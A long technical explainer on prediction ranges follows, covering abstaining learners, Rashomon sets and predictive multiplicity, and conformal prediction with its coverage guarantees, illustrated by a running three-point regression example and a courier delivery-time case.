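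With finitely many candidate models and no noise, the learner predicts when all the models that fit the data so far agree, and abstains otherwise. After each abstention it sees the true output, which rules out at least one model, so it abstains at most N − 1 times for N models. This works only if one of the candidates is exactly right. In noise-free linear regression with n inputs, the learner can predict whenever the new case is a linear combination of cases already seen, so it abstains at most n times. With noise, the known limit on abstentions grows as n³/ε⁴ for tolerance ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

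The same rule applies to the feasible set with noise of at most 0.5. At input 4, the midpoint of the range, 4.17, is within 0.43 of every line in the set, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.5 can safely predict the line's value. With a tolerance of 0.4, it would have to abstain at 4 and could predict only for inputs up to about 3.7.

Requiring every model that fits the data to agree can force a learner to abstain very often. Balsubramani gives the example of finding the one string of n bits that has a positive label. A learner that always guesses "negative" makes a single mistake. A KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, because until then the models that still fit the data don't all predict the same label. If the learner is allowed k mistakes, (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are enough for N models. With a million models, allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions from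 999,999 to 2,000.

### Models that are almost as good as the best one

Often nobody knows a limit on the noise. The analyst can then choose only a tolerance ε and use a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within ε of the lowest achievable loss. The name comes from Leo Breiman and refers to a Japanese film (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018, *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*).

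For least squares, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid in the space of parameters, centred on the best fit. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give the closed-form ends for any quantity that is linear in the parameters, which includes a prediction. In the running example, the sum of squared errors at slope θ is 0.135 + 14(θ − 1.05)². Allowing ε = 0.1 above the minimum admits slopes from 0.966 to 1.134, and the range at input 4 is

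4.2 ± √(0.1 · 16 / 14), or 3.86 to 4.54.

This is the formula for set-valued regression with q = S + ε, so a tolerance of 0.1 admits the same lines as a total noise limit of 0.235. With a noise limit below 0.135, no lines would remain, and the analyst would know that something is wrong. A Rashomon set always contains the best model, even if that model fits terribly, so its range gives no such warning.

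*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) applies the idea to models that output a probability, such as the risk that a borrower defaults. It defines a person's viable prediction range as the range from the lowest to the highest risk that any near-optimal model assigns them. In one of the paper's illustrations, two models with almost the same accuracy make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one assigns a person a risk of 9.3% and the other 40%.

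They also found that, with a tolerance of 1%, 95.8% of people in a sleep apnea dataset had a risk estimate that at least one near-optimal model would change by at least 20 percentage points. However, switching to any single one of those models would change the estimates of at most 1.2% of people by that much. The ends of different people's ranges come from different models, so no model produces everyone's worst case at once. In a dataset for predicting rearrest, changes of at least 20 points were possible for 98% of Hispanic people, compared with 49% of white and 39% of African American people.

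### What it costs to find the ends

Least squares needs the least computation. The analyst factors one matrix, after which each new input takes only a short calculation. The width of the range is proportional to the square root of the tolerance ε, so a tolerance four times as large makes the range twice as wide, and the same work gives the range for every ε.

When a model has several parameters and each measurement has its own noise limit, finding the range of predictions requires linear programming. Each observation adds two linear constraints, and each new input requires a minimization and a maximization. The computation grows with the number of observations, although Xu and Li mention faster variants. Other convex losses lead to convex programs, in which any locally best solution is also the best overall. Coker and colleagues work this out for the support vector machine, which separates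 two classes with a boundary. In their example, all models within 5% of the lowest loss put a new case on the same side of the boundary, but its scaled distance from the boundary ranges from 0.4 to 1.6.

Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to drop a measurement, make the range harder to compute. Suppose the noise is at most 0.2 but one of the three measurements may be an outlier. Dropping the first leaves no line that fits the other two, dropping the second leaves slopes from 1.033 to 1.167, and dropping the third leaves only the slope 1.0. At input 4, the line can therefore take the value 4.0 or any value from 4.13 to 4.67, with a gap between 4.0 and 4.13. Watson-Daniels and colleagues warn that viable prediction ranges can also have such gaps, since the minimum and maximum do not show whether acceptable models predict every value in between. Three cases are easy to check by hand, but there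 are about 17 trillion ways to drop 10 observations out of 100.

A mixed-integer program handles such decisions without listing them all. The solver keeps the best solution found so far as an inner bound. It also computes an outer bound, a limit that no solution can beat, by allowing fractions in place of yes-or-no values. It splits the problem into smaller cases, discards those that cannot improve on the best solution, and stops when the two bounds meet. The answer is then guaranteed to be optimal, though in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

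Watson-Daniels and colleagues used such a program to find the largest number of people whose estimates a single model could change. Coker and colleagues describe one that gives the ends of a range directly. Noor-E-Alam and Rudin asked whether smoking causes bone fractures. The answer can depend on how the analyst matches smokers with non-smokers, so their program computed the highest and lowest p-values over all reasonable matchings. With at least 30 pairs in which the two people had different outcomes, the highest p-value was 0.003, so no reasonable choice of matching could overturn the result.

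For neural networks, no practical method finds the exact ends of the range. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls listing the whole Rashomon set generally intractable, and the exceptions are special classes such as sparse decision trees, where an algorithm can rule out large groups of trees at once. Researchers train a network many times from different random starting points and keep the good ones. This gives an inner bound, which may be far from the true end because training minimizes loss and doesn't search for extreme predictions.

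*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) concludes that the larger of two such estimates is better. Its own method takes one trained network, randomly switches off or perturbs some of its weights, and keeps the variants whose loss stays low. This was between 20 and 5,000 times faster than the alternatives, so it can examine many more models in the same time. The paper also describes adversarial weight perturbation, which pushes the weights in whichever direction changes one particular prediction most while keeping the loss within the tolerance, but both methods still give inner bounds.

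A search over a grid can do slightly better if the loss is convex. For each person, Watson-Daniels and colleagues fit the best model that assigns a risk of at least 10%, 20% and so on, and keep the models whose loss is within the tolerance. If the model for 40% qualifies and the one for 50% does not, the upper end of the range is at least 40%. It must also be below 50%, because the solver found the lowest possible loss for a risk of at least 50%, and that loss exceeds the tolerance. With a neural network, a failed search does not rule out higher risks, because a better-aimed search might have succeeded.

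### The choices behind the range

The obvious objection is that the range depends on someone's choice of noise limit, tolerance and model class. In the running example, the line's range at input 4 is 0.2 wide with a noise limit of 0.3 and 2.53 wide with a limit of 1. The model class matters even more. If we keep the limit at 0.5 but let the line cross the vertical axis anywhere, the range grows from 3.73–4.60 to 3.35–5.35. Allowing parabolas widens it to 2.2–9.2.

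Coker and colleagues reply that an ordinary point prediction depends on the same choices but does not show them. They call their range a hacking interval, since it shows how far an analyst could move the result by making other reasonable choices. In a small example, averaging the five nearest observations gives a prediction of 0.60, while using other numbers close to five gives predictions from 0.57 to 0.70. Coker and colleagues concede that someone must still justify the permitted choices, and suggest basing them on what recent papers in the field have done, or plotting the range against the amount of freedom allowed.

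The plot is useful because a reader who disagrees with the tolerance can look up another one. It works less well for the choice of model class, because classes have no natural scale. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, search across several model classes and their training settings at once. On nine datasets, they found that the disagreement among good models can differ from the disagreement within a single class. Their set contains only models that the chosen training procedures produce, and they approximate it by sampling, so its range is again an inner bound. Someone still has to choose which classes to include.

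A noise limit is easier to defend than a tolerance on the loss. It is in the units of the outcome, so an engineer who knows the instrument can argue about it. The data can show that the limit is too small, but not that it is too large. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) says only that the tolerance depends on the application. Watson-Daniels and colleagues recommend matching it to the uncertainty in the best model's measured performance, which can be estimated, for example, by resampling the data. Laberge and colleagues increase it until the good models disagree on too many statements for the explanation to be useful. That is a sensible way to get a usable explanation, but it doesn't make the resulting range any more likely to contain the truth.

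A different criticism is that the most extreme models set the minimum and maximum. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) tried to measure how reliably models predict what an individual cell will become, using the smallest margin that any acceptable model gave. It found that, as the set of models broadens, this margin reflects the most extreme model admitted more than it reflects the cell. This is a serious problem if the range's width is meant to rank cases by difficulty, but it matters less for the cautious rule of Eising and Cortés, which needs the worst case whichever model it comes from.

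Some of the disagreement may also be unnecessary. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* observes that when two models differ substantially over a whole region of inputs, at least one of them must be wrong there. Held-out data can show which one, and the method then corrects its predictions in that region. Repeating this for the pairs that disagreed most often brought disagreement close to zero. A wide range is therefore worth checking against available data before it is reported, in case the data would narrow it. A narrow range may still be wrong, because the method finds errors only where models disagree and misses those they share.

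### From a tolerance to a probability

A range over models has no coverage guarantee unless something links these choices to probability. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to house prices and allowed about $200 of extra error. For a house that sold for $466,000, predictions from the models in the Rashomon set ran from $350,000 to $415,000. In another example, they trained five neural networks, all with errors that were small compared with the variation in the outcome. At one input, the networks predicted between 9.05 and 10.05, but the true value of the function was 10.36. The house price includes noise that the models are not meant to predict, but noise cannot explain the second miss.

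The coverage of a range built from a noise limit depends on the probability that the errors stay within that limit. Suppose the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.26, the estimate from the running example. Each error then has a 94.6% chance of being at most 0.5 in size. All three past errors and the next one stay within the limit with a probability of 80%, so the range from 3.23 to 5.10 has at least 80% coverage if the line is the right model. This guarantee weakens with more data. With 50 observations, the chance that every error stays within the limit is only 6%, and a single larger error can remove the true line from the feasible set. If the noise has no hard limit, the analyst must therefore raise the assumed limit as observations accumulate.

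Coker and colleagues show that if the loss comes from a probability model, a suitable tolerance turns the range from a Rashomon set into a standard confidence interval. In the running example, the 90% interval for the average outcome ran from 3.39 to 5.01. The Rashomon range is identical if ε is 0.576, which is 2.92² times the estimated noise variance. The tolerance of 0.1 used above corresponds to a confidence level of only about 65%, which can't be determined from the tolerance alone.

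The right tolerance also depends on the amount of data. A common choice is to accept models whose average loss is at most a fixed percentage, such as 1%, above the minimum. As observations accumulate, the range for a fixed tolerance settles at a constant width, while a confidence interval keeps shrinking. The fixed tolerance describes which models a reasonable analyst might have used, and more data does not change how many of them are within 1% of the best.

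The loss so far has been measured on a sample, where a model that is good in the population can look bad by chance. For losses with known upper and lower limits, *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a theorem for recovering the population's Rashomon set from a finite sample by enlarging the tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, can be used to estimate how much to enlarge it. For a million models, 10,000 observations and a loss between 0 and 1, adding 0.029 to the cutoff for an acceptable loss is enough to keep every good model with 95% probability. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) constructs an inner and an outer set that hold at a stated confidence level for all tolerances at once, so an analyst can choose the tolerance ε after seeing the results.

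## Ranges from a statistical test: conformal prediction

Attaching a probability to a range of acceptable models requires an assumption about the noise, such as a limit on its size or the shape of its distribution. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption. Like the textbook prediction interval, it keeps every output that a statistical test does not reject, but its test only ranks the new case's error among the errors of the other cases.

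In the running example, least squares fits the line to the three observations, so the line will usually miss a fourth by more than it misses those three. A range based on the original fit's errors on the training data would therefore be too narrow. Full conformal prediction removes this difference by including the candidate in the fit.

### Testing one candidate at a time

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the full procedure. For each candidate output y, it comes to five steps:

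1. Add the new input, paired with y, to the n training cases.
2. Refit the model to all n + 1 cases.
3. Give every case a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the case fits with the others. The usual choice is the absolute residual, the distance between the output and the refitted model's prediction.
4. Compute p(y), the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the candidate's own.
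5. Keep y if p(y) is greater than α, and reject it otherwise.

For a 75% set in the running example, α is 0.25. The table shows the test for the candidates 5 and 6 at input 4.

| Candidate | Refitted slope | Errors at inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Candidate's error | p(y) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.157 | 0.04, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.37 | 2/4 | kept |
| 6 | 1.290 | 0.09, 0.78, 0.57 | 0.84 | 1/4 | rejected |

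The candidate value 5 has the third-smallest error of the four, so it doesn't stand out. The candidate value 6 has the largest error. It lies 1.8 above the original line, but refitting with it moves the line closer, so its error is only 0.84.

Testing every candidate this way gives a 75% set from 1.95 to 5.70. The set extends further below 4.2 than above it because a low candidate tilts the line away from the third observation, so that observation's error grows almost as fast as the candidate's. The textbook prediction interval at the same level, which assumes normal noise, runs from 3.59 to 4.81. With three observations, dropping that assumption makes the range about three times as wide.

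With three observations, p(y) is always at least 1/4, so the test rejects no value at the 10% level and the 90% set is the whole number line. A finite 90% set requires at least nine observations, and a finite 95% set requires at least 19.

### Why the set contains the true value

The guarantee requires the data, including the new case, to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, because it also holds for names drawn from a hat without replacement, where each draw affects the next.

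The proof needs to consider only one candidate, the true output. With the true output filled in, the n + 1 cases are exchangeable. If the fitting method ignores the order of the cases, their scores are exchangeable too. Assuming no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest, each with probability 1/(n + 1). The test rejects the true output only if its score is among the k largest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability of this is

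k / (n + 1) ≤ α,

so the set contains the true output with probability at least 1 − α. Ties can only increase p(y), which makes a wrong rejection less likely.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. It doesn't depend on the fits with wrong candidates, which affect only how many wrong values stay in the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The method therefore can't reach its target just by returning very large sets, unless the model is so poor that large sets are necessary.

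This guarantee, like the one for the narrowest band, does not cover an input of 4 chosen because it lies beyond the data, since exchangeability then fails. For example, a useless model that always predicts zero has errors of 1.2, 1.8 and 3.3 on the three observations, so its 75% range is −3.3 to 3.3 for every input. This range is valid for new inputs drawn in the same way as the old ones, but it will almost certainly miss the output at input 4, where outputs have probably risen to about 4.

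Data collected over time raise the same problem. If a machine wears out and its errors grow, the latest case is more likely than the earlier ones to have the largest score. Dewolf and colleagues warn that dependence between successive measurements in a time series may invalidate the guarantee.

### Fitting the model only once

For some models, exact algorithms avoid refitting for every candidate. Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, avoids it for every model. The analyst fits the model f on one part of the data and computes the absolute residuals on the other part, the m calibration cases. The range at a new input x is

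f(x) ± q, where q is the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration residual.

The brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses m + 1 rather than m because the new case is ranked too. For a 90% interval with 100 calibration cases, q is the 91st smallest residual. If the formula gives a rank above m, q is infinite.

The same proof applies because the calibration cases played no part in the fit, so their residuals and the new case's residual are exchangeable. The cases used for fitting don't have to come from the same source as the calibration cases, so an analyst can calibrate a model that someone else trained years ago on a few hundred recent cases.

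In the running example, suppose we fit the line to the first two observations and calibrate on the third. The slope is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. The line predicts 2.88 at input 3, where the output was 3.3, so the only calibration residual is 0.42. At input 4 the line predicts 3.84, so the interval is 3.42 to 4.26.

This interval guarantees only 50% coverage, because a new residual is as likely to be above the single calibration residual as below it. For 75% coverage, the formula requires the second smallest calibration residual, but there is only one, so the interval is infinite. Full conformal prediction produced a finite 75% set from the same three observations. Its 50% set, from 3.75 to 4.45, is also narrower than the split interval.

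The split interval also depends on an arbitrary choice of which observation to calibrate on. Calibrating on the second observation instead gives 4.02 to 4.86, and calibrating on the first gives 3.99 to 4.32. Each of the three intervals has the same 50% guarantee, but an analyst who calculated all three and reported the narrowest would lose that guarantee.

### How many cases to set aside

The extra width from splitting the data shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) compared split and full conformal prediction on simulated outcomes confined to a fixed range. In the setting with the narrowest intervals, the split intervals were on average 13% wider than the full ones with 50 cases, 3% wider with 100, and less than 1% wider with 500.

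Some of the extra width with 50 cases comes from rounding. If half of them are used for calibration, a 90% interval uses the 24th smallest of 25 residuals, which gives coverage of 24/26, or 92.3%. In the simulation, the split intervals had 92.4% coverage, compared with 90.4% for the full version.

The analyst also has to divide the data between fitting and calibration. Using more data for fitting makes the model more accurate and the intervals narrower, but leaves less for calibration, which makes q less stable. Dewolf and colleagues found that using 75% of the data for fitting instead of 50% made the intervals 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in average coverage. When they used the full dataset for both fitting and calibration, coverage dropped sharply for some models, because a model's errors on its own training data are too small, which made q too small.

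Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, come closer to recommending the opposite. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many synthetic datasets. It takes a new table of training cases as part of its input and predicts from them without being retrained. With a fixed total number of labelled cases, Park and colleagues found that larger calibration sets brought coverage closer to its target but made point predictions less accurate. For TabPFN, one of their two models, using between half and two thirds of the cases for fitting seemed a good balance on the dataset they examined most closely.

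The two results are compatible. Dewolf and colleagues averaged coverage over many random splits, which largely cancels out the errors of individual calibration sets. Park and colleagues measured how far coverage strayed from the target in each run, which matters more to someone who will calibrate only once. A pretrained model also gains less from extra fitting cases than a network trained from scratch.

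### Letting the width vary

With the absolute residual as the score, split conformal intervals have the same width at every input. If the noise varies across inputs, the intervals are too wide for inputs with little noise and too narrow for those with a lot, even when 90% of all cases fall inside. The proof works for any score, so an analyst can choose one that adapts the width to the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

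A normalised score divides the residual by an estimate σ(x) of the typical error at that input:

|y − f(x)| / σ(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± q · σ(x).

The estimate σ(x) may be a standard deviation that the model itself predicts, or the spread of the outputs among the nearest training cases. If we expect errors in the running example to grow in proportion to the input, we can set σ(x) = x. The calibration residual of 0.42 at input 3 then becomes a score of 0.42/3 = 0.14. The interval at input 4 is 3.84 ± 0.56, or 3.28 to 4.40, which is a third wider than before. If σ(x) is wrong, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the intervals will be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

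Normalised intervals are still symmetric around the prediction. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, can also produce lopsided ones. It starts from a lower and an upper quantile estimate, l(x) and u(x), and uses the score

max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The score is the signed distance from the output to the nearer end of the interval, positive if the output lies outside and negative if it lies inside. The corrected interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q, so a positive q widens the interval and a negative q shrinks it.

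Quantile regression on the first two observations gives a lower line with slope 0.9 and an upper line with slope 1.2. At input 3, the interval between them is 2.7 to 3.6. The output of 3.3 is inside it, 0.3 from the upper end, so the score is −0.3. The interval at input 4 therefore shrinks by 0.3 at each end, from 3.6–4.8 to 3.9–4.5. The guarantee is again only 50%.

Intervals built from fitted quantiles tend to have too little coverage, and this correction makes up the shortfall. It also lets the analyst estimate less extreme quantiles, which have more data around them. For a 90% interval, the analyst can estimate the 10% and 90% quantiles, and the correction raises the coverage to 90%. Dewolf and colleagues caution that the intervals can become too wide if the analyst chooses the quantiles badly.

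CQR moves both ends by the same amount at every input. *CLEAR* (2025) instead uses two calibration parameters to balance the scales of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty from quantiles fitted to the residuals and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of models. An interval can then widen where the models disagree without also widening where the data are merely noisy.

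Some outputs fall into two separate groups, such as the arrival time of a parcel that comes in the morning or the evening. For these, Park and colleagues score an output y by the total probability, under the model's predicted distribution, of all values at least as likely as y. The resulting set contains the most likely values and can leave a gap between the two groups. On simulated data with two groups, these sets were 15% to 56% shorter than the CQR intervals from the same predictions, and both methods had coverage close to the 95% target.

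### Four families of methods, before and after correction

An analyst can apply the same correction to almost any method that produces intervals. In 2021, Dewolf and colleagues tested this on four families of methods. Bayesian methods update a prior distribution over models with the data. Ensemble methods use the spread among several models' predictions. Direct methods include quantile regression, and conformal methods calibrate an ordinary point prediction.

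The comparison used ten datasets of 135 to 52,397 cases, on subjects including concrete strength, crime, road traffic and comments on blog posts. The target coverage was 90%, and the results are averages over 50 random splits into training and test data. The corrected versions used half of the training data for training and the other half for calibration. The table gives the lowest and highest average coverage on any dataset.

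| Method | Family | Coverage before correction | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (eight datasets) | Bayesian | 78–93% | 86–90% |
| Approximate Gaussian process | Bayesian | 89–98% | 89–90% |
| Dropout ensemble | Ensemble | 31–96% | 90–91% |
| Dropout ensemble with predicted noise | Ensemble | 87–100% | 90–91% |
| Deep ensemble | Ensemble | 88–100% | 89–91% |
| Quantile regression | Direct | 81–100% | 90% |
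| Neural network point prediction | Conformal | – | 90–91% |
| Random forest point prediction | Conformal | – | 89–91% |

The dropout ensemble makes several predictions, each with random parts of a network switched off, and treats their spread as the uncertainty. That spread leaves out the noise in the data, which explains why coverage was as low as 31%. The version that also predicts this noise and includes it in the uncertainty did far better, even without correction.

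After correction, nearly all the averages were within about one percentage point of 90%. The exception was the exact Gaussian process on a dataset about ship engines, which covered only 86%. With random splits, the theorem makes a shortfall that large extremely unlikely, so the cause is probably a problem in the computation.

Correction narrowed some intervals and widened others. On the ship-engine data, quantile regression had covered 99.7% of cases, and correction made its intervals 30% narrower. On a simulated robot-arm dataset, correction brought the deep ensemble's coverage down from 95% to 90%, yet its intervals became 58% wider. Training on half the data had made the model much worse, reducing the share of the variation in the outcome that it explained from 93% to 70%. Dewolf and colleagues found that methods with roughly correct coverage from the start tended to give narrower intervals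 without the correction.

Correct coverage also didn't make the intervals informative. On data about pupils' test results, correction raised the dropout ensemble's coverage from 31% to 90% but made its intervals four times as wide. They spanned 3.10 standard deviations of the outcome, almost as much as the 3.24 spanned by the middle 90% of past results, a range that ignores all the inputs. No method was best on every dataset. On two very skewed datasets, deep ensembles gave intervals about a hundred times as wide as those of the other methods, and the intervals were still unreasonably wide after correction.

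### Newer models

Later comparisons confirm that average coverage no longer distinguishes calibrated methods. *PCS-UQ* (2025) tested three methods on 17 datasets: split conformal prediction, a normalised version, and a variant that calibrates by resampling. All three reached the 90% coverage target on every dataset. The paper's own method did too, and its intervals were clearly narrower on 15 of the 17.

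Some newer models need less correction than the methods Dewolf and colleagues tested. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tabular foundation models with older methods on 81 regression datasets of up to 10,000 cases each. The foundation models' 90% intervals covered close to 90% of cases without any calibration. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, had much wider intervals that covered more than 90% of cases. Boosted trees trained for quantile regression had the widest intervals but covered far fewer than 90%.

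Zhao and colleagues then applied nine conformal corrections to the foundation models and BART, including ones based on absolute residuals, normalised residuals and CQR. With CQR, BART's coverage fell to about 90% and its intervals became considerably narrower. The foundation models' results changed much less. Two versions of TabPFN had covered slightly too few cases, so their intervals widened. Even after correction, all seven foundation models had narrower intervals than BART, because calibration doesn't make the underlying model more accurate. The more elaborate corrections, which adapt to the input, sometimes returned infinite intervals when the target coverage was high.

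Park and colleagues found a clearer benefit from applying conformal correction to foundation models. They gave an uncalibrated model all 1,536 labelled cases to learn from and a calibrated one only 512, reserving the other 1,024 for calibration. On average over nine simulated problems, the calibrated version's coverage was closer to the 95% target for both TabPFN and TabICL. The simulations included rapid oscillations, sudden jumps and skewed noise, which may be harder for these models than typical tables. An analyst rarely knows in advance which kind of problem a new dataset will be, and can't check without some held-out cases.

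## What a coverage guarantee does and does not promise

A conformal method with 90% coverage succeeds 90% of the time on average over everything random: the data used for fitting and calibration, and the new case. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Someone who will use a single calibrated model, or who cares about a single kind of case, needs a narrower average. If C(x) is the set reported at input x and D is the data, the three kinds of coverage are

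- marginal: P(Y ∈ C(X)),
- training-conditional: P(Y ∈ C(X) | D), the share of new cases that the sets will contain, given the data already drawn,
- input-conditional: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x), the share of cases with exactly the input x whose output lies in the set.

The proof for conformal prediction covers only marginal coverage.

### A good average with a badly served group

Suppose a courier company predicts delivery times. Four fifths of its deliveries go to city addresses, where the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The rest go to rural addresses, where the standard deviation is 29 minutes. Split conformal prediction with absolute residuals and plenty of calibration data gives every customer the same interval, 23.3 minutes either side of the prediction. It contains 98% of city deliveries and 58% of rural ones, and the overall coverage is

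0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%.

The method meets its overall coverage guarantee, but the actual time falls outside the interval for two in five rural customers. Margins of 16.4 minutes either side of the prediction for city addresses and 47.7 minutes for rural ones would give both groups 90% coverage. The average margin would also fall slightly, to 22.7 minutes.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose predicted ranges for a drug's effect on blood pressure are right for 95% of patients. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

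### Luck in the calibration data

Training-conditional coverage is easier to control. For split conformal prediction with independent cases and no ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution whose mean is the marginal coverage. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point.

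An analyst who wants more certainty can choose a stricter threshold. Taking the 95th smallest of the 99 residuals, rather than the 90th, leaves only a 2.5% chance that the true coverage is below 90%.

Full conformal prediction has no such general guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, at a 90% target and with enough data, there is a nearly 10% chance that the training data will produce prediction sets that miss every future case. The score is contrived, and ordinary scores may behave well, but the marginal guarantee alone does not rule out such a failure.

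### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

If the input has only a few possible values, an analyst can calibrate separately for each one, but this fails when inputs are continuous. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that any method that guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must return sets of infinite expected length.

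In the running example, 1,000 is an absurd output at input 4. Suppose a second world is identical to ours except that one case in a million is exactly the pair (4, 1000). Ordinary cases have continuous inputs, so they practically never land on exactly 4. In the second world, an input of exactly 4 therefore always comes with an output of 1,000, and a method with 90% coverage at every input must include 1,000 in its predicted set there at least 90% of the time.

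Three observations from the second world will almost certainly include none of the rare cases, so they will look just like three observations from ours. The method's set at input 4 depends only on those observations, so in our world it must also include 1,000 with a probability of at least 90% minus three in a million. Making the rare cases even rarer shrinks the three in a million toward zero. The same argument works for any other number, so the set has infinite length at least 90% of the time. That is no better than choosing at random between the whole number line and an empty set.

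A method that guarantees coverage at every input, even for badly behaved data, has to return useless sets even when the real data are smooth and well behaved. One can avoid this by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the input, so that nearby cases are informative. Barber and colleagues cite methods that then approach the target coverage at every input as the data grow, but the guarantee depends on that assumption.

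One compromise is to require coverage only in groups above a minimum size. Running an ordinary method at 99.5% guarantees 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of that group. With normal noise, this widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations on either side. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. "Every group" includes groups that nobody would define in advance, such as all inputs whose outcomes happened to be extreme, and covering that group means covering extreme outcomes.

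### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

If the analyst specifies the groups in advance, Mondrian conformal prediction can guarantee the target coverage in each one. It does this by setting a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases. Each group therefore needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite 90% interval, and when a group has few cases, its threshold depends heavily on which cases happen to be sampled.

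Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested this on a Pew Research Center survey of 4,591 Americans. The outcome was one of five answers about the expected impact of AI, from "very positive" to "very negative", rather than a number. With a single threshold, the sets from their best model contained the true answer 90.5% of the time. Across 12 groups defined by race and education, the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds increased the gap to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger.

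Much of that gap is probably measurement noise. The smallest group had about 30 people in each test set, so its measured coverage would vary by around 5 points even if its true coverage were exactly 90%. When Rafe and Das first averaged each group's coverage over all the splits, the groups ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3% under the single threshold. Separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst-covered group, Black college graduates, from 86.7% to 92.5%, but they also raised it in groups that already had too much. Blending each group's threshold with the overall one gave a gap of 13.3 points.

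Mondrian groups cannot overlap, which is awkward for someone who wants coverage both for women and for people over 60. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction. They use the fact that coverage equals 1 − α at every input exactly when

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the output and 0 if it does not. If the equation holds only for constant functions, the result is marginal coverage. If it holds for a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, coverage is correct in that group. The analyst chooses a list of functions, and the method fits a threshold that varies with x by applying quantile regression to the calibration scores.

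For k groups, n calibration cases and a group that makes up a share p of the population, coverage in that group lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + k/((n + 1)p). With a 90% target, five groups, 999 cases and a group that makes up one tenth of the population, that is between 90% and 95%. A randomized version gives exactly 90% coverage. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that group coverage was accurate for both this approach and its own, and worse for split conformal prediction. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) gives bounds that hold with high probability for a whole class of subgroups. The analyst raises a constant to include smaller subgroups.

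*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) treats the error rate as a function of the neighbourhood around an input and limits its overall size, for example its root mean square. The courier's error rates are 2% and 42%, with an average of 10% but a root mean square of 19%, so its intervals would fail a 10% limit on the root mean square. Under that limit, at most one neighbourhood in nine can have an error rate of 30% or more, while a 10% limit on the average would allow one in three.

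### When the new cases are different

All these guarantees require the new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the courier expands and rural addresses grow from a fifth of deliveries to half. Delivery times at each kind of address stay the same, but overall coverage falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 58% = 78%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and output does not.

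*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for a change in the mix of inputs by weighting each calibration case by how common its input is among the new cases divided by how common it was among the old ones. City deliveries fell from 80% to 50% of cases, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Rural deliveries rose from 20% to 50%, so each gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is then the 90% quantile of the weighted scores, with the new case's own weight assigned to an infinite score as a safety margin. The courier's interval grows from 23 to about 37 minutes either side, and overall coverage returns to 90%. Coverage remains unequal between the groups, at nearly 100% in the city and 80% at rural addresses.

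Separate thresholds for the two groups would have needed no correction, because 90% coverage in each group gives 90% coverage in any mixture of them. More generally, *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) points out that coverage within a region is the same as coverage after a shift in which every new case comes from that region. Gibbs and colleagues' method therefore also protects against any shift whose weights are a combination of the chosen functions.

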